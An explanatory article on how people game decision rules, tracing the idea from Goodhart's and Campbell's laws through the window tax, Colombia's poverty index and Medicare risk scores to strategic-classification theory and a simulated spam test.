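# Gaming of algorithmic decisions by the people they assess

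## Decision rules, proxies and what counts as gaming

Banks, universities, employers and search engines use rules to sort people and documents, and people with a stake in the outcome change the rule's inputs to get a better result. This is commonly called gaming the system. Computer scientists study it as strategic classification, and lawyers and economists have their own literatures on it. Interest has grown as trained models have replaced clerks and published formulas in making such decisions.

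A hypothetical lender approves every applicant with a credit score of 660 or more. In its past records, 94 of every 100 borrowers just above that cut-off repaid, compared with 88 of every 100 at 640. An applicant at 640 learns that the score depends partly on how much of her card limit she is using. She borrows from her brother to clear the card for a month, which raises her score to 665. Her total debt and income are unchanged, and her chance of repaying is still 88 in 100, but the lender treats it as 94. One such applicant costs the lender almost nothing. If most people at 640 do the same, the repayment rate just above the cut-off falls towards 88 in 100, and the cut-off no longer separates them from borrowers who are more likely to repay.

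The cut-off is a *decision rule*, a procedure that turns recorded facts about a case into a decision, whether a clerk, a formula or a trained model applies it. The person, firm or website under assessment is the *decision subject*. The lender cares about future repayment, which it can't yet observe, so it relies on a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for the quality the assessor cares about. Bambauer and Zarsky (2018), in *The Algorithm Game*, call that quality the "key characteristic". They argue that anyone who distinguishes between applicants has to estimate it from proxies. This includes human interviewers, even when they follow instinctive rules they aren't aware of. The only alternative is to treat everyone in the pool alike, by queue or lottery.

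*Gaming* means changing a proxy to get a better decision without changing the quality the proxy stands for. *Improvement* means changing the quality itself, so that the person deserves the better decision. Bambauer and Zarsky give the example of a programme that estimates people's health from their food purchases and Fitbit data. Someone who starts to exercise and eat well raises the estimate and becomes healthier, while someone who buys carrots, leaves them uneaten and straps the Fitbit to the dog raises only the estimate.

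Most real rules use several layers of proxies. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, work through an invented parole system. The data are a proxy for facts about the prisoner, and may be wrong, as when someone mistypes the number of arrests. The system uses those facts (arrests, past jobs, gang membership, conduct in prison) to predict the likelihood of rearrest. Rearrest is in turn a proxy for whether the prisoner will commit a violent crime, which is what the parole board wants to know. A prisoner can behave better in prison, or could in principle falsify the data, but he can't change the board's choice to predict rearrest, and Cofone and Strandburg conclude that publishing that choice does not help him game the system.

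### Lying, fraud and breaking in

Every entry on the applicant's credit file was true when the lender read it, including the zero card balance. An applicant who invents a salary instead gives the lender a false record without changing the facts. Bambauer and Zarsky count this as a kind of gaming, which they call altered input. Cofone and Strandburg distinguish it from altered conduct, where the subject changes the behaviour recorded in the data, and they regard altered conduct as the realistic threat to automated decisions.

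The narrower usage is better here because the defences differ. A lender can catch an invented salary by asking the employer, but checking a gamed card balance will only confirm that the balance is zero. Breaking into the database to change the record is a third case, a matter for database security. Cofone and Strandburg think such break-ins are too difficult and costly for most decision subjects.

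Fraud, the legal category for deception for gain, can occur together with gaming. A thief with a stolen card may keep each purchase small because he believes that the bank monitors amounts. He defrauds the bank or the cardholder, and he also games the bank's detector, since the small purchases are real and his dishonesty is unchanged. Some conduct is hard to classify. When someone puts a Fitbit on a dog, the dog does take the steps that the device counts, and Bambauer and Zarsky concede that the trick could count as either altered input or altered conduct.

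### Three hard cases

*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019) distinguishes gaming from improvement by their causal effects. A response to a rule is improvement if it causes a positive change in the outcome that the rule predicts, and gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome. The test is counterfactual because it depends on how an applicant would have turned out if she had changed her features, given where she started.

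An applicant who borrows from her brother to pay down a credit card the week before applying for a loan is gaming. It is harder to say whether an applicant who uses her savings is gaming too. Her net worth is the same before and after, and if she runs the balance up again next month, her habits have not changed either. But she has shown that she had the savings, and a person without them could not have copied her so easily. Cofone and Strandburg draw on signalling theory, the part of game theory about how people convey what others cannot see, to argue that a proxy is informative when it is easy to acquire for people who have the quality it stands for and hard for people who lack it. If the applicant keeps her balance down permanently, she may also become more likely to repay.

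Legal scholars disagree about cases similar to this one. Bambauer and Zarsky classify it as gaming when a prospective home buyer starts to use credit cards and dutifully pays them off, because doing so does not make him a more responsible debtor. Cofone and Strandburg describe an applicant who learns that the score rewards paying debts on time and keeping borrowing low relative to salary, and then does both. They think her true creditworthiness probably improves. The two pairs define gaming in nearly the same way, but they differ on the factual question of whether people who take up a habit for the sake of a score go on to repay more often.

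People also disagree about whether hiring an exam tutor is gaming. *Learnability Gaps of Strategic Classification* (2024) gives two clear cases, treating cheating to pass an exam as gaming and studying hard as improvement. A tutor usually provides some of each, since an hour on algebra makes the pupil better at algebra, while an hour on when to guess makes her better only at that exam. Bambauer and Zarsky classify preparation courses for the SAT, the American college admission test, as gaming because a crash course has no hope of meaningfully changing anyone's readiness for college. They also say in passing that a trick may improve the underlying quality a little and still be gaming if it raises the estimate far more. That suggests treating the distinction as a matter of degree, based on how much of the rise in the score reflects a rise in the quality.

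The web page is the most unusual of the three because its quality depends on the query as well as the page. A search engine's operator wants to know how useful the page is to a person who typed a particular query. If a clinic's page uses only the term "otolaryngology", adding "ear, nose and throat doctor" doesn't change the treatment on offer, but it makes the page a better answer for patients who need that treatment, because they can now find and understand it. Adding the names of diseases the clinic doesn't treat makes the page a worse answer, even though it may rank higher. The two edits can be hard to tell apart by counting words.

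Early formal work on the subject avoided these difficulties by assuming that every response is cosmetic, changing a person's features but not their true label. Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues (2026), who describe this assumption in *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements*, find it too restrictive, since coursework can improve academic readiness and financial discipline can improve repayment. In their own model, they assume that the link between features and outcomes survives the change, so a person who acquires better-looking features becomes as likely to have a good outcome as people who already had them. This is plausible for coursework but plainly false for the applicant whose brother helped, and a lender who assumed it would keep expecting 94 repayments in 100.

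An assessor who has only the file usually cannot tell whether a person has gamed the rule or improved. *Shaping Human-AI Interactions to Provide Improvement Pathways and Balance Competing Objectives* (2026) centres on this problem. Its agents both game and improve, and the classifier receives only the features they report. To tell the two apart, someone has to check later outcomes, such as whether borrowers repaid, students passed their first year of college, or readers found what they wanted.

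Fooling a rule does not always produce a wrong decision. Cofone and Strandburg mention job applicants who alter their names to escape the bias that a model has picked up from past hiring, which they call error correction. This meets the definition of gaming because it changes the proxy but not the applicant's ability, yet the resulting decision may be right by the employer's own standard. *Exploitability* therefore refers only to how far, and how easily, decision subjects can obtain decisions that are wrong by the assessor's own standard. How easily they can do so depends on the *manipulation cost*, which is the money, effort or risk involved in changing a feature by a given amount.

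### Goodhart, Campbell and Lucas

Between 1974 and 1976 three social scientists described more general versions of the lender's problem. The economist Charles Goodhart presented his at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. Central banks had been guiding policy by statistical relationships between money and the rest of the economy, and those relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart remarked that any such regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In a recollection reposted as *Goodhart's Law* (2018), he says he intended the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line".

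Campbell's law comes from the psychologist Donald Campbell, who presented it in Hungary in May 1974 and published it in *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more decision-makers rely on a social indicator, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it and the more it will distort the activity it is meant to monitor. The claim about distorting the activity goes beyond Goodhart's law. Campbell thought achievement tests could be good indicators when teachers aimed at general competence, but that once the scores became the goal, they would stop measuring what pupils know and the teaching would get worse.

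The Lucas critique gives one reason why such relationships break. In the 1970s, economists used past data to estimate how households and firms behaved, then used those estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Robert Lucas objected in 1976 that people's choices depend on the policy in force, so changing the policy alters the relationships they had estimated. A model could forecast well in the short term and still be no use for predicting the effects of a different policy.

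Lucas's argument holds even if nobody is trying to fool the government. Gaming is the special case in which people change their behaviour to move the assessor's measurement. The lender estimated its figure of 94 from borrowers who had little reason to clear a card for a month, but its rule then gave them a reason to do so.

### What makes a rule exploitable

People can game a decision rule only if it relies on a loose proxy that they can alter. Cofone and Strandburg imagine an employer who prefers tall applicants for a job stocking shelves. The employer could publish this preference without any risk of gaming, because applicants can't change their height. If people can alter the proxy, four other properties may make the rule easier to exploit.

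A rule is *transparent* if the decision subjects know its features and weights. Cofone and Strandburg stress that the weights matter, because subjects who know only the features have to guess which to change and by how much.

A rule may also be *fixed*, meaning that it treats the same inputs the same way until someone revises it. Cofone and Strandburg contrast a model, which is fixed in this sense, with a judge or interviewer, who may notice that everyone has begun to wear a suit and stop giving credit for suits. The interviewer has *discretion*, the freedom to weigh facts that no rule lists.

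Some rules allow repeated attempts, so a person may work out an unpublished rule by submitting many slightly different applications and comparing the results. Bambauer and Zarsky note that assessors take steps to stop outsiders from testing their systems this way. An annual examination gives candidates little chance to experiment.

Scale affects the damage gaming does more than how difficult it is. Fooling one gullible official gains one decision, but if a single model has replaced a thousand officials, a trick that works once works on every case they used to handle.

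A decision rule can have some of these properties without the others. A published tax threshold is known, fixed and applicable to millions of people, but each of them files one return a year. A secret model behind an online form may allow endless attempts. Cofone and Strandburg add that trained models often combine many features. They argue that this more often protects the model than makes it easier to game, because a subject must understand the combination and change several features together. How much protection secrecy and complexity give is disputed.

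### The precedent claim

A natural reply to anyone who worries about the gaming of machine decisions is that people have always gamed rules. Spelled out, this *precedent claim* has three parts:

1. People gamed published, fixed rules before anyone used AI to make decisions.
2. The same mechanism, a proxy that is cheaper to change than the quality behind it, explains how people game trained models.
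3. People game human judgement too, even where the assessor has wide discretion.

Each part needs its own evidence. Old records of rules and how people responded to them can settle the historical part. The claim about mechanism is harder to establish. It would be incomplete at best if trained models also failed in ways that a clerk with a checklist never did, for instance because of a change to the input that no human reader would notice or think relevant. A few fooled interviewers are enough to make the bare statement about human judgement true. A more useful comparison would measure how often people fool a human and a machine making the same decision, and how much effort or money that takes.

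Both law articles accept much of this. Cofone and Strandburg write that gaming is "neither new nor exclusive to machine learning algorithms". Bambauer and Zarsky say that humans and machines both apply rules to proxies, but that machine decisions are "more amenable to systematic gaming" because they are more rigid and consistent. One can therefore accept that gaming is old and still think there is more of it now.

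People can draw two conclusions from the precedent claim: that the exploitability of machine decision-makers is not new, and that it is therefore no reason to hold machines to stricter standards of reliability than people. The second conclusion follows from the first only if the old amount of gaming was tolerable and machines do not push it far above that level through scale or repetition. Someone who thinks that tax offices and examination boards were always too easy to game could accept the precedent claim and still demand stricter standards for people and machines alike. Novelty alone doesn't justify a special standard either, since a new form of gaming might be so rare or so easy to repair that it didn't need one.

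## Historical and administrative records: public rules gamed before machine learning

The first part of the precedent claim, that people gamed published rules before anyone used AI to decide cases, is the easiest to test because tax offices and benefit agencies keep records. Economists have searched these records for people whose circumstances fall exactly where a rule benefits them financially.

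### Counting cases at a threshold

A benefit might go to every household with a poverty score of 50 or less. If nobody responded to the rule, about as many households would score 51 as 50, because poverty doesn't change abruptly at the cut-off. Researchers use the number of households at scores further from the cut-off to estimate how many would be near it without the rule, then compare that estimate with the actual count. If they expect 1,000 households at each score but find 1,600 at 50 and 400 at 51, about 600 households probably moved from 51 to 50. Economists call this surplus *bunching*, and they can look for it under any rule with a cut-off, including one based on credit scores.

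Bunching methods depend on an estimate of what the numbers would have been without manipulation, which a World Bank methods post calls the "manipulation-free counterfactual". The post contrasts bunching with regression discontinuity, which compares people just above a threshold with people just below it to estimate a programme's effect. That comparison is fair only if nobody has sorted themselves across the threshold. Bunching researchers drop this assumption and estimate how many people sorted themselves.

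An excess can also have causes other than gaming by the people assessed. People round the numbers they report, and far more of them give their hourly wage as $10.00 than as $9.90, so there would be a spike at a $10 threshold even if nobody knew about the threshold. Some formulas can produce certain totals in more ways than others, which makes those totals more common. Officials may also change the numbers, as exam graders do when they raise a failing mark to a pass. And a factory just under a pollution limit may have reduced its pollution by installing a filter. The evidence for gaming is much stronger if the spike moves when the threshold does, or if it disappears when similar people answer a survey that doesn't affect any decision.

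People can game a rule based on a feature they can hardly change, such as height, if they can distort its measurement. Schwab and Oates (2014), in *The Window Tax*, cite an early example from the historian of statistics Stephen Stigler. The records of French conscripts' heights have too few men between 1.57 metres and just under 1.60, and too many below 1.57, the minimum height for the Imperial army. Either the men stooped or someone wrote down the wrong number.

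### The window tax

William III introduced the window tax in England in 1696 to tax wealth, and Parliament repealed it in 1851. Collectors could count windows from the street, whereas an earlier tax on hearths had sent them into people's homes to count fireplaces, which people resented. But the number of windows in a house was only loosely related to its owner's wealth. Adam Smith pointed out that a country house renting for £10 might have more windows than a London house renting for £500.

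The rates also rose in jumps. Between 1747 and 1757, owners paid no window tax on a house with nine windows or fewer. They paid sixpence on every window if the house had 10 to 14, ninepence if it had 15 to 19, and a shilling (12 pence) if it had 20 or more. The tenth window therefore cost its owner 60 pence a year, because it made the other nine taxable too. Economists call such a jump in the total bill a notch. A notch gives people a much stronger reason to stay just below the threshold than an ordinary tax bracket does, because a bracket's higher rate applies only to income above the threshold.

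Schwab and Oates collected tax records from those years for 493 houses, most of them in Ludlow, a market town in Shropshire. The table gives the share of houses at each notch and on either side of it. The last column is calculated from the tax rates.

| Windows at the notch | Houses with one fewer | Houses at the notch | Houses with one more | Extra tax for the next window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
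| 9 | 4.3% | 18.9% | 4.3% | 60 pence |
| 14 | 6.1% | 17.8% | 1.6% | 51 pence |
| 19 | 3.4% | 6.5% | 1.0% | 69 pence |

Schwab and Oates tested whether the three neighbouring counts could be equal. This is cruder than estimating a full counterfactual distribution, but the differences are so large that the choice of test hardly matters. In 1761 Parliament extended the tax to houses with eight or nine windows. In a second sample of 170 houses from 1761–65, 28.2% had exactly seven windows, compared with 3.0% in the earlier sample. The second sample comes from Wiltshire and Hampshire, so some of the difference could be regional, but it is hard to think of a regional taste that would leave only 5.3% of houses with six windows and 2.9% with eight. When Parliament extended the tax to houses with seven windows in 1766, the number of such houses in England and Wales fell by nearly two-thirds, according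 to a figure that Schwab and Oates take from the historian Dorothy George.

Schwab and Oates simulated 1,000 households, with and without the tax, to estimate how many had moved to a notch. In the simulation, 21.9% chose nine windows under the tax, and about a quarter of those would have chosen nine anyway. Across all notches, 29.7% of households stopped at one because of the tax. These estimates are rough because they depend on a guess about the price of a window, for which Schwab and Oates found no direct evidence.

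Bricking up a window fits the definition of gaming, since it changes the window count but not the household's wealth. But in Carlisle in 1781, a physician traced a typhus outbreak that killed 52 people to a house where six poor families had blocked every window they could do without. When a lender loses money to a gamed cut-off, the loss shows in its accounts. The Treasury also lost some revenue to blocked windows, but much of the harm fell on the families who gave up light and air to avoid the tax.

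### Colombia's poverty index

The Colombian records are useful because the scoring formula became known partway through the period they cover. In the early 1990s, the government began to direct social spending using an index that scored families from 0 (poorest) to 100. Municipal staff surveyed households door to door about housing, utilities, schooling and income, and a computer program supplied by the central government calculated the score from their answers. Urban families scoring 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Camacho and Conover (2010) examined about 18 million urban records from 1994 to 2003 in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*.

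Some time after July 1997 the government explained the formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. Camacho and Conover find no reliable break in the scores at 47 before then. From 1998 the number of people drops sharply just past 47, and the drop grows over the following years. The threshold was not new, but the pamphlet gave the formula's weights. Demand for low scores was also rising over the same period, because many families who had believed that an interview was enough to qualify them gradually learned that they needed a low score.

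Camacho and Conover then considered innocent explanations for the cliff at 47. The formula allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, and their totals have no jump at that score. When the researchers applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from their answers, the scores ran smoothly through the threshold. Colombia's 1999 recession should have pushed the whole distribution downwards, which would not explain a cliff at one score. Staff had not switched to interviewing in poorer neighbourhoods either.

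Most recorded scores match the answers on file, which suggests that people usually supplied or entered false answers rather than typing a lower total over the real one. In one municipality, staff recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day. All of them had the same score of 31, the same answers on schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry clerk. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people across the country with suspiciously similar answers. Of these, 97% fell below the threshold, compared with half of the respondents in the 1993 survey.

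In the six months before a mayoral vote, the break at 47 was also larger in places where the previous contest had been close. Camacho and Conover (2011) found no such relationship when they repeated the test on months further from the vote. In the abstract of the published article, they call the sudden break corrupt behaviour. Earlier, they write, some politicians had only timed the interviews to suit elections.

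It is uncertain how much of the total was the officials' doing. The 2010 draft gives a rough estimate of three million people with altered scores, equal to a third of the number who should have qualified. The 415,000 suspicious records account for at most about one in seven of them. The rest may include subtler edits by officials, favours from interviewers and lies by families. Camacho and Conover mention stories of families who hid their possessions or borrowed one another's children for the interview. The timing suggests that officials were responsible, since they received the pamphlet, but nobody has worked out how many of the three million cases were due to each cause.

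Most of this was falsification as the term is used here, because the recorded facts were untrue, and at least some of the people responsible worked for the assessor. It supports the precedent claim less directly than the bricked-up windows do, but it shows how quickly a published formula can lose its value when the people who enter the data have a reason to distort it.

### Medicare's risk scores

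Older Americans can get Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, directly from the government or through a private insurer under Medicare Advantage. The government pays the insurer a fixed amount for each member, scaled by a risk score that it computes largely from the member's recorded diagnoses using published weights. Without an adjustment like this, insurers would profit most by designing plans that only healthy people want.

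One more qualifying diagnosis can raise the payment whatever the member's starting score, so this rule has no threshold where gaming would show up as a spike. Researchers instead have to estimate what the same people would have scored in traditional Medicare, where doctors have less reason to record every diagnosis because most of their payments don't depend on it. Geruso and Layton (2020) estimate in *Upcoding* that private-plan members' scores are 6% to 16% above that level. UT Austin's announcement of their working paper (2015) adds that the highest scores came from the most integrated insurers, such as those owned by physicians. That makes sense, because an insurer needs the cooperation of whoever writes the medical record.

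An insurer can be overpaid even when every diagnosis it records is true. Suppose that of every 100 people with a condition, 60 are seriously ill and each cost $3,000 a year more than a healthy person, while 40 have mild cases that cost nothing extra. Doctors in traditional Medicare record only the serious cases. The government estimates the condition's weight from those records and pays insurers $3,000 for each diagnosis. An insurer that looks harder and records all 100 cases then collects $300,000 for patients whose illness costs $180,000. As with the lender's figure of 94 repayments in 100, the rule changed the behaviour on which the estimate was based.

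In the latest official estimate, *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, projects that risk scores in private plans will be about 10% higher in 2026 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. A reduction required by law narrows the gap to about 4%, which costs $22 billion. This is part of $76 billion in excess spending, most of which occurs because people who cost less than their scores predict tend to choose private plans. MedPAC attributes the extra diagnoses behind the higher scores to more thorough recording, fraud and other causes that it cannot fully separate, so only an unknown part of the $22 billion comes from dishonesty.

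Insurers dispute the estimate. *Before You Read MedPAC's March Report* (Buck, 2026), a memo for an industry lobby group, cites an analysis that puts the coding difference at 1.5% to 2%, compared with MedPAC's 10%. The lobby group has an interest in the lower number, but the analysis is by leaders of the government agency that runs Medicare. Even 1.5% of the $615 billion that the programme pays private plans each year would be about $9 billion.

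### Why a precise rule invites avoidance

In all three cases the government fixed the content of the rule before people acted. Legal theorists contrast this with a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", which a judge makes precise only afterwards. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference as one of timing. Lawmakers work out the content of a rule once, in advance. With a standard, each person has to guess what a judge will decide, and each judge has to work out the content again. Rules are therefore more efficient when the same question comes up very often, because the drafting is done once for many cases.

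The timing also explains the avoidance. A householder in Ludlow could read that the tenth window cost 60 pence and stop at nine. If assessors had instead been required to charge each household what it could fairly afford, nobody could have known in advance exactly where the tax would rise, and bricking up a window would have achieved nothing if the assessor could see the owner's carriage. But Kaplow's analysis implies that this vagueness has a drawback. People follow a rule more closely than a standard because they can more easily find out what it requires, so a vague standard also makes it harder for honest households to pay the right amount.

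Kaplow warns against confusing when a law's content is set with how detailed it is, since a rule can be complex and a standard simple. A common objection to rules is that they catch harmless cases and miss harmful ones, but a more detailed rule can often reduce these errors. The window tax made both errors. It undercharged rich Londoners with few windows, and in 1848 a Cambridge professor was still paying it on a hole in the wall of his coal cellar.

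Standards can also be gamed. If the law requires a firm to take reasonable precautions, and what counts as reasonable depends on their cost, the firm can overstate that cost because it knows it better than the judge does. Households also have a reason to bribe an assessor who decides what they can afford. Schwab and Oates report that bribery was common under the window tax even though the assessors only had to count windows.

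A vague standard blocks one kind of gaming, in which people read a rule and change just enough to fall outside it. But applying a vague standard costs more per case than an office with 18 million families to assess can easily afford.

### How institutions responded

Officials usually responded to gaming by changing the formula first. In 2003, Colombia began a second census of the poor with a new questionnaire and a secret formula, and it limited interviews before elections in certain municipalities. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents manipulation by individuals in the second census too.

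Medicare instead made its published formula less sensitive to manipulation. In 2015 Geruso had urged regulators to give less weight to the conditions that insurers could most easily manipulate. The current version, which MedPAC (2026) describes in a June summary, drops some conditions and constrains the weights of others. The government phased it in between 2024 and 2026, and MedPAC estimates in its March report that it reduced the coding difference by 2.9 percentage points in each of those years. The formula also loses some predictive value. If a dropped condition does raise the cost of care, insurers again have a reason to avoid people who have it, which is the problem the scores are meant to solve.

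The law also requires a flat cut of at least 5.9% in every private plan's scores. This needs no investigation, but it applies equally to plans that code heavily and plans that don't. In 2024, 16% of members were in plans whose extra coding came to less than the cut, while eight organisations coded more than 20% above traditional Medicare and so kept most of their gain. A narrower remedy is to refuse diagnoses from the sources that insurers use most aggressively. About half of the extra coding comes from searches through old medical records and from health risk assessments, according to a comment letter by Arnold Ventures (2026), a philanthropic organisation that cites MedPAC for the figure. When the government proposed limits on such record searches for 2027, analysts at Brookings replied that the benefit would depend on how many of the diagnoses insurers managed to submit by another route,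 and that a larger flat cut might achieve as much with less paperwork.

Audits work best against made-up information. Medicare's auditors compare the diagnoses an insurer submitted with the patients' medical records and can demand repayment for any the records don't support. A similar check would catch a clerk who recorded the same personal details for 45,000 people. But an audit would find nothing wrong with the 40 mild cases in the example above, because those patients do have the condition.

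When a manoeuvre leaves the official record accurate, legislators have had to penalise the manoeuvre itself. Under the early window tax, householders commonly boarded up windows until the collector had gone, or put a few sacks of grain in a living room and called it a store. An act of 1747 imposed a fine of 20 shillings, which was 20 to 40 times the tax on a window, for every window that a household blocked and later reopened without telling the surveyor. Schwab and Oates think the fine reduced evasion considerably, so they trust the window counts from after 1747. Yet those counts contain the spikes at 9, 14 and 19 windows. The fine did not affect people who gave up windows permanently, and it may have led some householders to brick up windows that they had previously boarded up only for the collector's visit.

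Banks in the United States must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 to the Treasury, so people with $18,000 to deposit began bringing in $9,000 on each of two days. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split a transaction in order to avoid the report, even if the money came from a legal source. The deposits are real and each would be lawful on its own, so the offence depends on the depositor's purpose. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994) the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that the depositor knew splitting was illegal, and Congress removed that requirement within the year. Some shopkeepers who regularly made small deposits of legitimate takings had their accounts seized, and in 2019 Congress restricted such seizures by the tax authority to money that came from an illegal source or that someone had split up to hide another crime.

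Tax law has a more general safeguard against gaming. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), a taxpayer had set up a company, passed shares through it and dissolved it within a week, following the wording of the statute on corporate reorganisations. The Supreme Court refused her the lower tax because the arrangement had no business purpose. Congress wrote a related test into the tax code in 2010. Under this test, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position apart from the tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving tax. This is close to the distinction between gaming and improvement, written as a standard that supplements the precise rules. Most taxpayers can still rely on those rules, and a court steps in only where someone has followed the words to a result that the legislature plainly didn't want. The standard does create some uncertainty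 for honest taxpayers close to the line.

### Whether the safeguards help the precedent claim

The records leave little doubt that people gamed public rules before machine learning. Householders were responding to published thresholds in the 1740s, and a published table of weights still costs Medicare billions. It is harder to conclude from this that exploitability is no reason to hold machines to a stricter standard.

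Legislators mostly did not treat earlier gaming as tolerable. Parliament set a fine at many times the tax, and Congress made it a crime for people to split up deposits of their own money to avoid reporting requirements. These precedents combined rules with penalties and auditing. A bank that replaces its clerks with a model and stops checking whether applicants' card balances stay down after the loan can't appeal to them, because it has dropped the auditing.

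These safeguards, however, depend very little on who or what applies the rule. An auditor can compare a claim with a medical record whether a clerk or a model priced the claim, and a legislature can punish gaming in either case. To this extent, the history supports equal safeguards for human and machine decisions rather than greater reliability for machines alone. The scale of machine decisions doesn't obviously change this, since Medicare's formula already sets payments for about 35 million people in private plans.

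Speed and cost might distinguish machine-learning systems from these older rules. The fine for reopened windows came 51 years after the window tax began, and Colombia's cliff at a score of 47 lasted about five years before the government replaced the formula. Medicare still expects to overpay, even after a revision and a flat cut. Such slow repairs are tolerable where people respond through builders, elections or annual payments, but much less so where they can try a new trick every few minutes. The strongest safeguard, the purpose test, also needs a person who can hear evidence about why someone acted. A court can spend days on one taxpayer's week-old company, but a spam filter has to classify each message in a fraction of a second and for almost no money.

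## Theory: classification as a game between assessor and assessed

Fines and audits take effect only after someone has gamed a rule. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) asked whether an assessor could instead choose a rule that limits the damage from gaming, even if everyone knows exactly how the rule works. Earlier computer scientists had modelled spam filtering as a game in which one side's gain was the other's loss. Hardt and colleagues thought this model fit a college and its applicants poorly, since both sides gain when the college admits a good student.

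Their opening example is the number of books in a family's home, which predicts how well the children do at school. If a school used that number to choose pupils, parents could fill an attic with unread books before applying.

### The model

The assessor moves first by publishing a rule *f* that accepts or rejects each possible set of features. The decision subject sees the rule and may then change his true features *x* to *x′*, at a cost *c(x, x′)*. The assessor has to apply her rule to *x′*, but she succeeds only if the decision is right for his original features *x*. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move before the other responds.

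The subject's *best response* is the change that gives him the largest gain after its cost:

$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'} \; \big[\, f(x') - c(x, x') \,\big]$$

If the rule already accepts him, he does nothing. Otherwise he finds the cheapest set of features that the rule accepts, and moves there if the cost is less than acceptance is worth to him. The assessor anticipates this and looks for the rule that makes the most correct decisions once everyone has responded:

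$$\max_{f} \; \Pr\big[\, h(x) = f(\Delta(x)) \,\big]$$

Here *h(x)* is the correct decision for a person with true features *x*. A *strategy-robust rule* is one that the assessor has fitted in advance to the behaviour it will provoke. Hardt and colleagues write acceptance as 1 and rejection as −1, so their subjects will bear a cost of up to 2 to change the result. Most later papers use 1 and 0, which makes acceptance worth 1. The choice affects only the unit of cost, and the example below uses 1 and 0.

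### A cut-off of 600

Suppose that every borrower with an honest credit score of 600 or more repays, and every borrower below 600 defaults. A loan is worth 1 to each applicant. Raising a score costs 0.02 a point, so nobody will pay for more than 50 points. If the lender publishes a cut-off of 600, everyone from 550 up gets a loan, and the lender loses money on those between 550 and 599. (An applicant at exactly 550 spends as much as he gains. The example assumes that people who break even go ahead.)

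The lender can correct this by publishing a cut-off of 650. Only applicants who start at 600 or above can afford to reach it, so every decision is right again. But qualified applicants between 600 and 649 now have to buy points they didn't need before. Someone at 625 pays 0.5, and someone at 600 pays the full value of the loan.

The higher cut-off hasn't stopped the gaming, but qualified applicants now buy the points, where unqualified ones did before. A researcher looking for bunching in the lender's files would find a spike at 650 and nobody between 600 and 649, even though the lender no longer makes mistakes. A spike at a threshold is therefore good evidence that people respond to the rule, but not that the rule is exploitable, because that depends on whether the people in the spike deserved the decision.

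### When the assessor can find a good rule

The lender in the example only has to add 50 to the cut-off. Most assessors use many features, and they have to work out from past cases who is qualified. Hardt and colleagues show that a similar shortcut still works if costs are *separable*, which means that they have the form

$$c(x, x') = \max\{0,\; c_2(x') - c_1(x)\}$$

In the simplest case, every set of features has a price. Moving to a more expensive set costs the difference, and moving to a cheaper one is free. For example, a family that has 50 books and wants 100 pays for the extra 50.

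The price reduces each person's features to one number. Once the assessor accepts a set of features with a given price, everyone who can afford that price will change their features to match and be accepted. She loses nothing by also accepting every other set with the same price or a higher one, so she only has to choose a cut-off price. For each past case, the algorithm takes the price of the person's features and adds the most a person would pay to change them. It treats each total as a possible cut-off, counts the mistakes it would have caused if everyone had best-responded, and keeps the cut-off with the fewest.

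Given enough past cases, this rule will very probably be almost as accurate as the best possible rule. By the paper's formula, a 95% chance of coming within ten percentage points of the best rule's accuracy requires roughly 400,000 cases. That is a worst-case bound, and far fewer may be enough in practice.

Even the best possible rule can classify people poorly. If books were free, every family would own as many as admission required, and a school that looked only at books would have to admit everyone or nobody. The guarantee is relative to the best accuracy achievable against gaming, which may be much lower than the accuracy the same features could give if nobody gamed them.

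The assumption that costs are separable is also a problem. If each feature costs a fixed amount per unit to change, an assessor using the shortcut would weight features by that cost, whether or not they predict anything. This follows from a property of separable costs that Sundaram, Vullikanti and colleagues (2020) point out in *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification*. For any two sets of feature values, moving between them must cost nothing in at least one direction. Either a student with a school average of 85 and an SAT score of 1500 could exchange them at no cost for an average of 95 and a score of 1300, or a student with the second record could exchange it at no cost for the first. In reality both changes take work, because students are good at different things.

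Hardt and colleagues prove that, for costs in general, finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard. No known method solves every large problem of this kind in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This remains true even if costs behave like ordinary distances and the assessor already knows the right decision for every person. The problem is hard because accepting one set of features also lets in everyone who would find it worthwhile to reach it. The assessor wants to accept sets that many qualified people and few unqualified people can reach, but these groups may overlap in complicated ways. In the proof, acceptance is worth 2 and every change costs either 1.5 or 2.5, so each change is either clearly worthwhile or clearly not. The proof arranges these costs so that the assessor can do better than rejecting everyone only by solving a logic puzzle known to be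 hard.

This result concerns the worst case and very accurate solutions, so a lender may still find a decent rule for its own applicants. An assessor can also represent any cost function as the minimum of several separable ones. A version of the algorithm then works, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of separable functions needed.

### A test with simulated spammers

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 7,076 user tips, half of them spam, from Apontador, a Brazilian site where people recommend and review places. They chose 15 features and guessed how much changing each would cost a spammer. They set a high cost for deleting a web address, since a spam message earns less without its link, and a tenth of that cost for adding words.

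They then compared their classifier with a standard one that ignored gaming, letting simulated spammers best-respond to each. To keep the comparison fair, they made their classifier's assumed costs wrong, by adding random errors to them and by giving the spammers' true costs a term that isn't separable. Their classifier was still more accurate once there was even a small amount of gaming. A hybrid, which treated the standard classifier's output as one more feature that is costly to change, was more accurate still over a range of settings.

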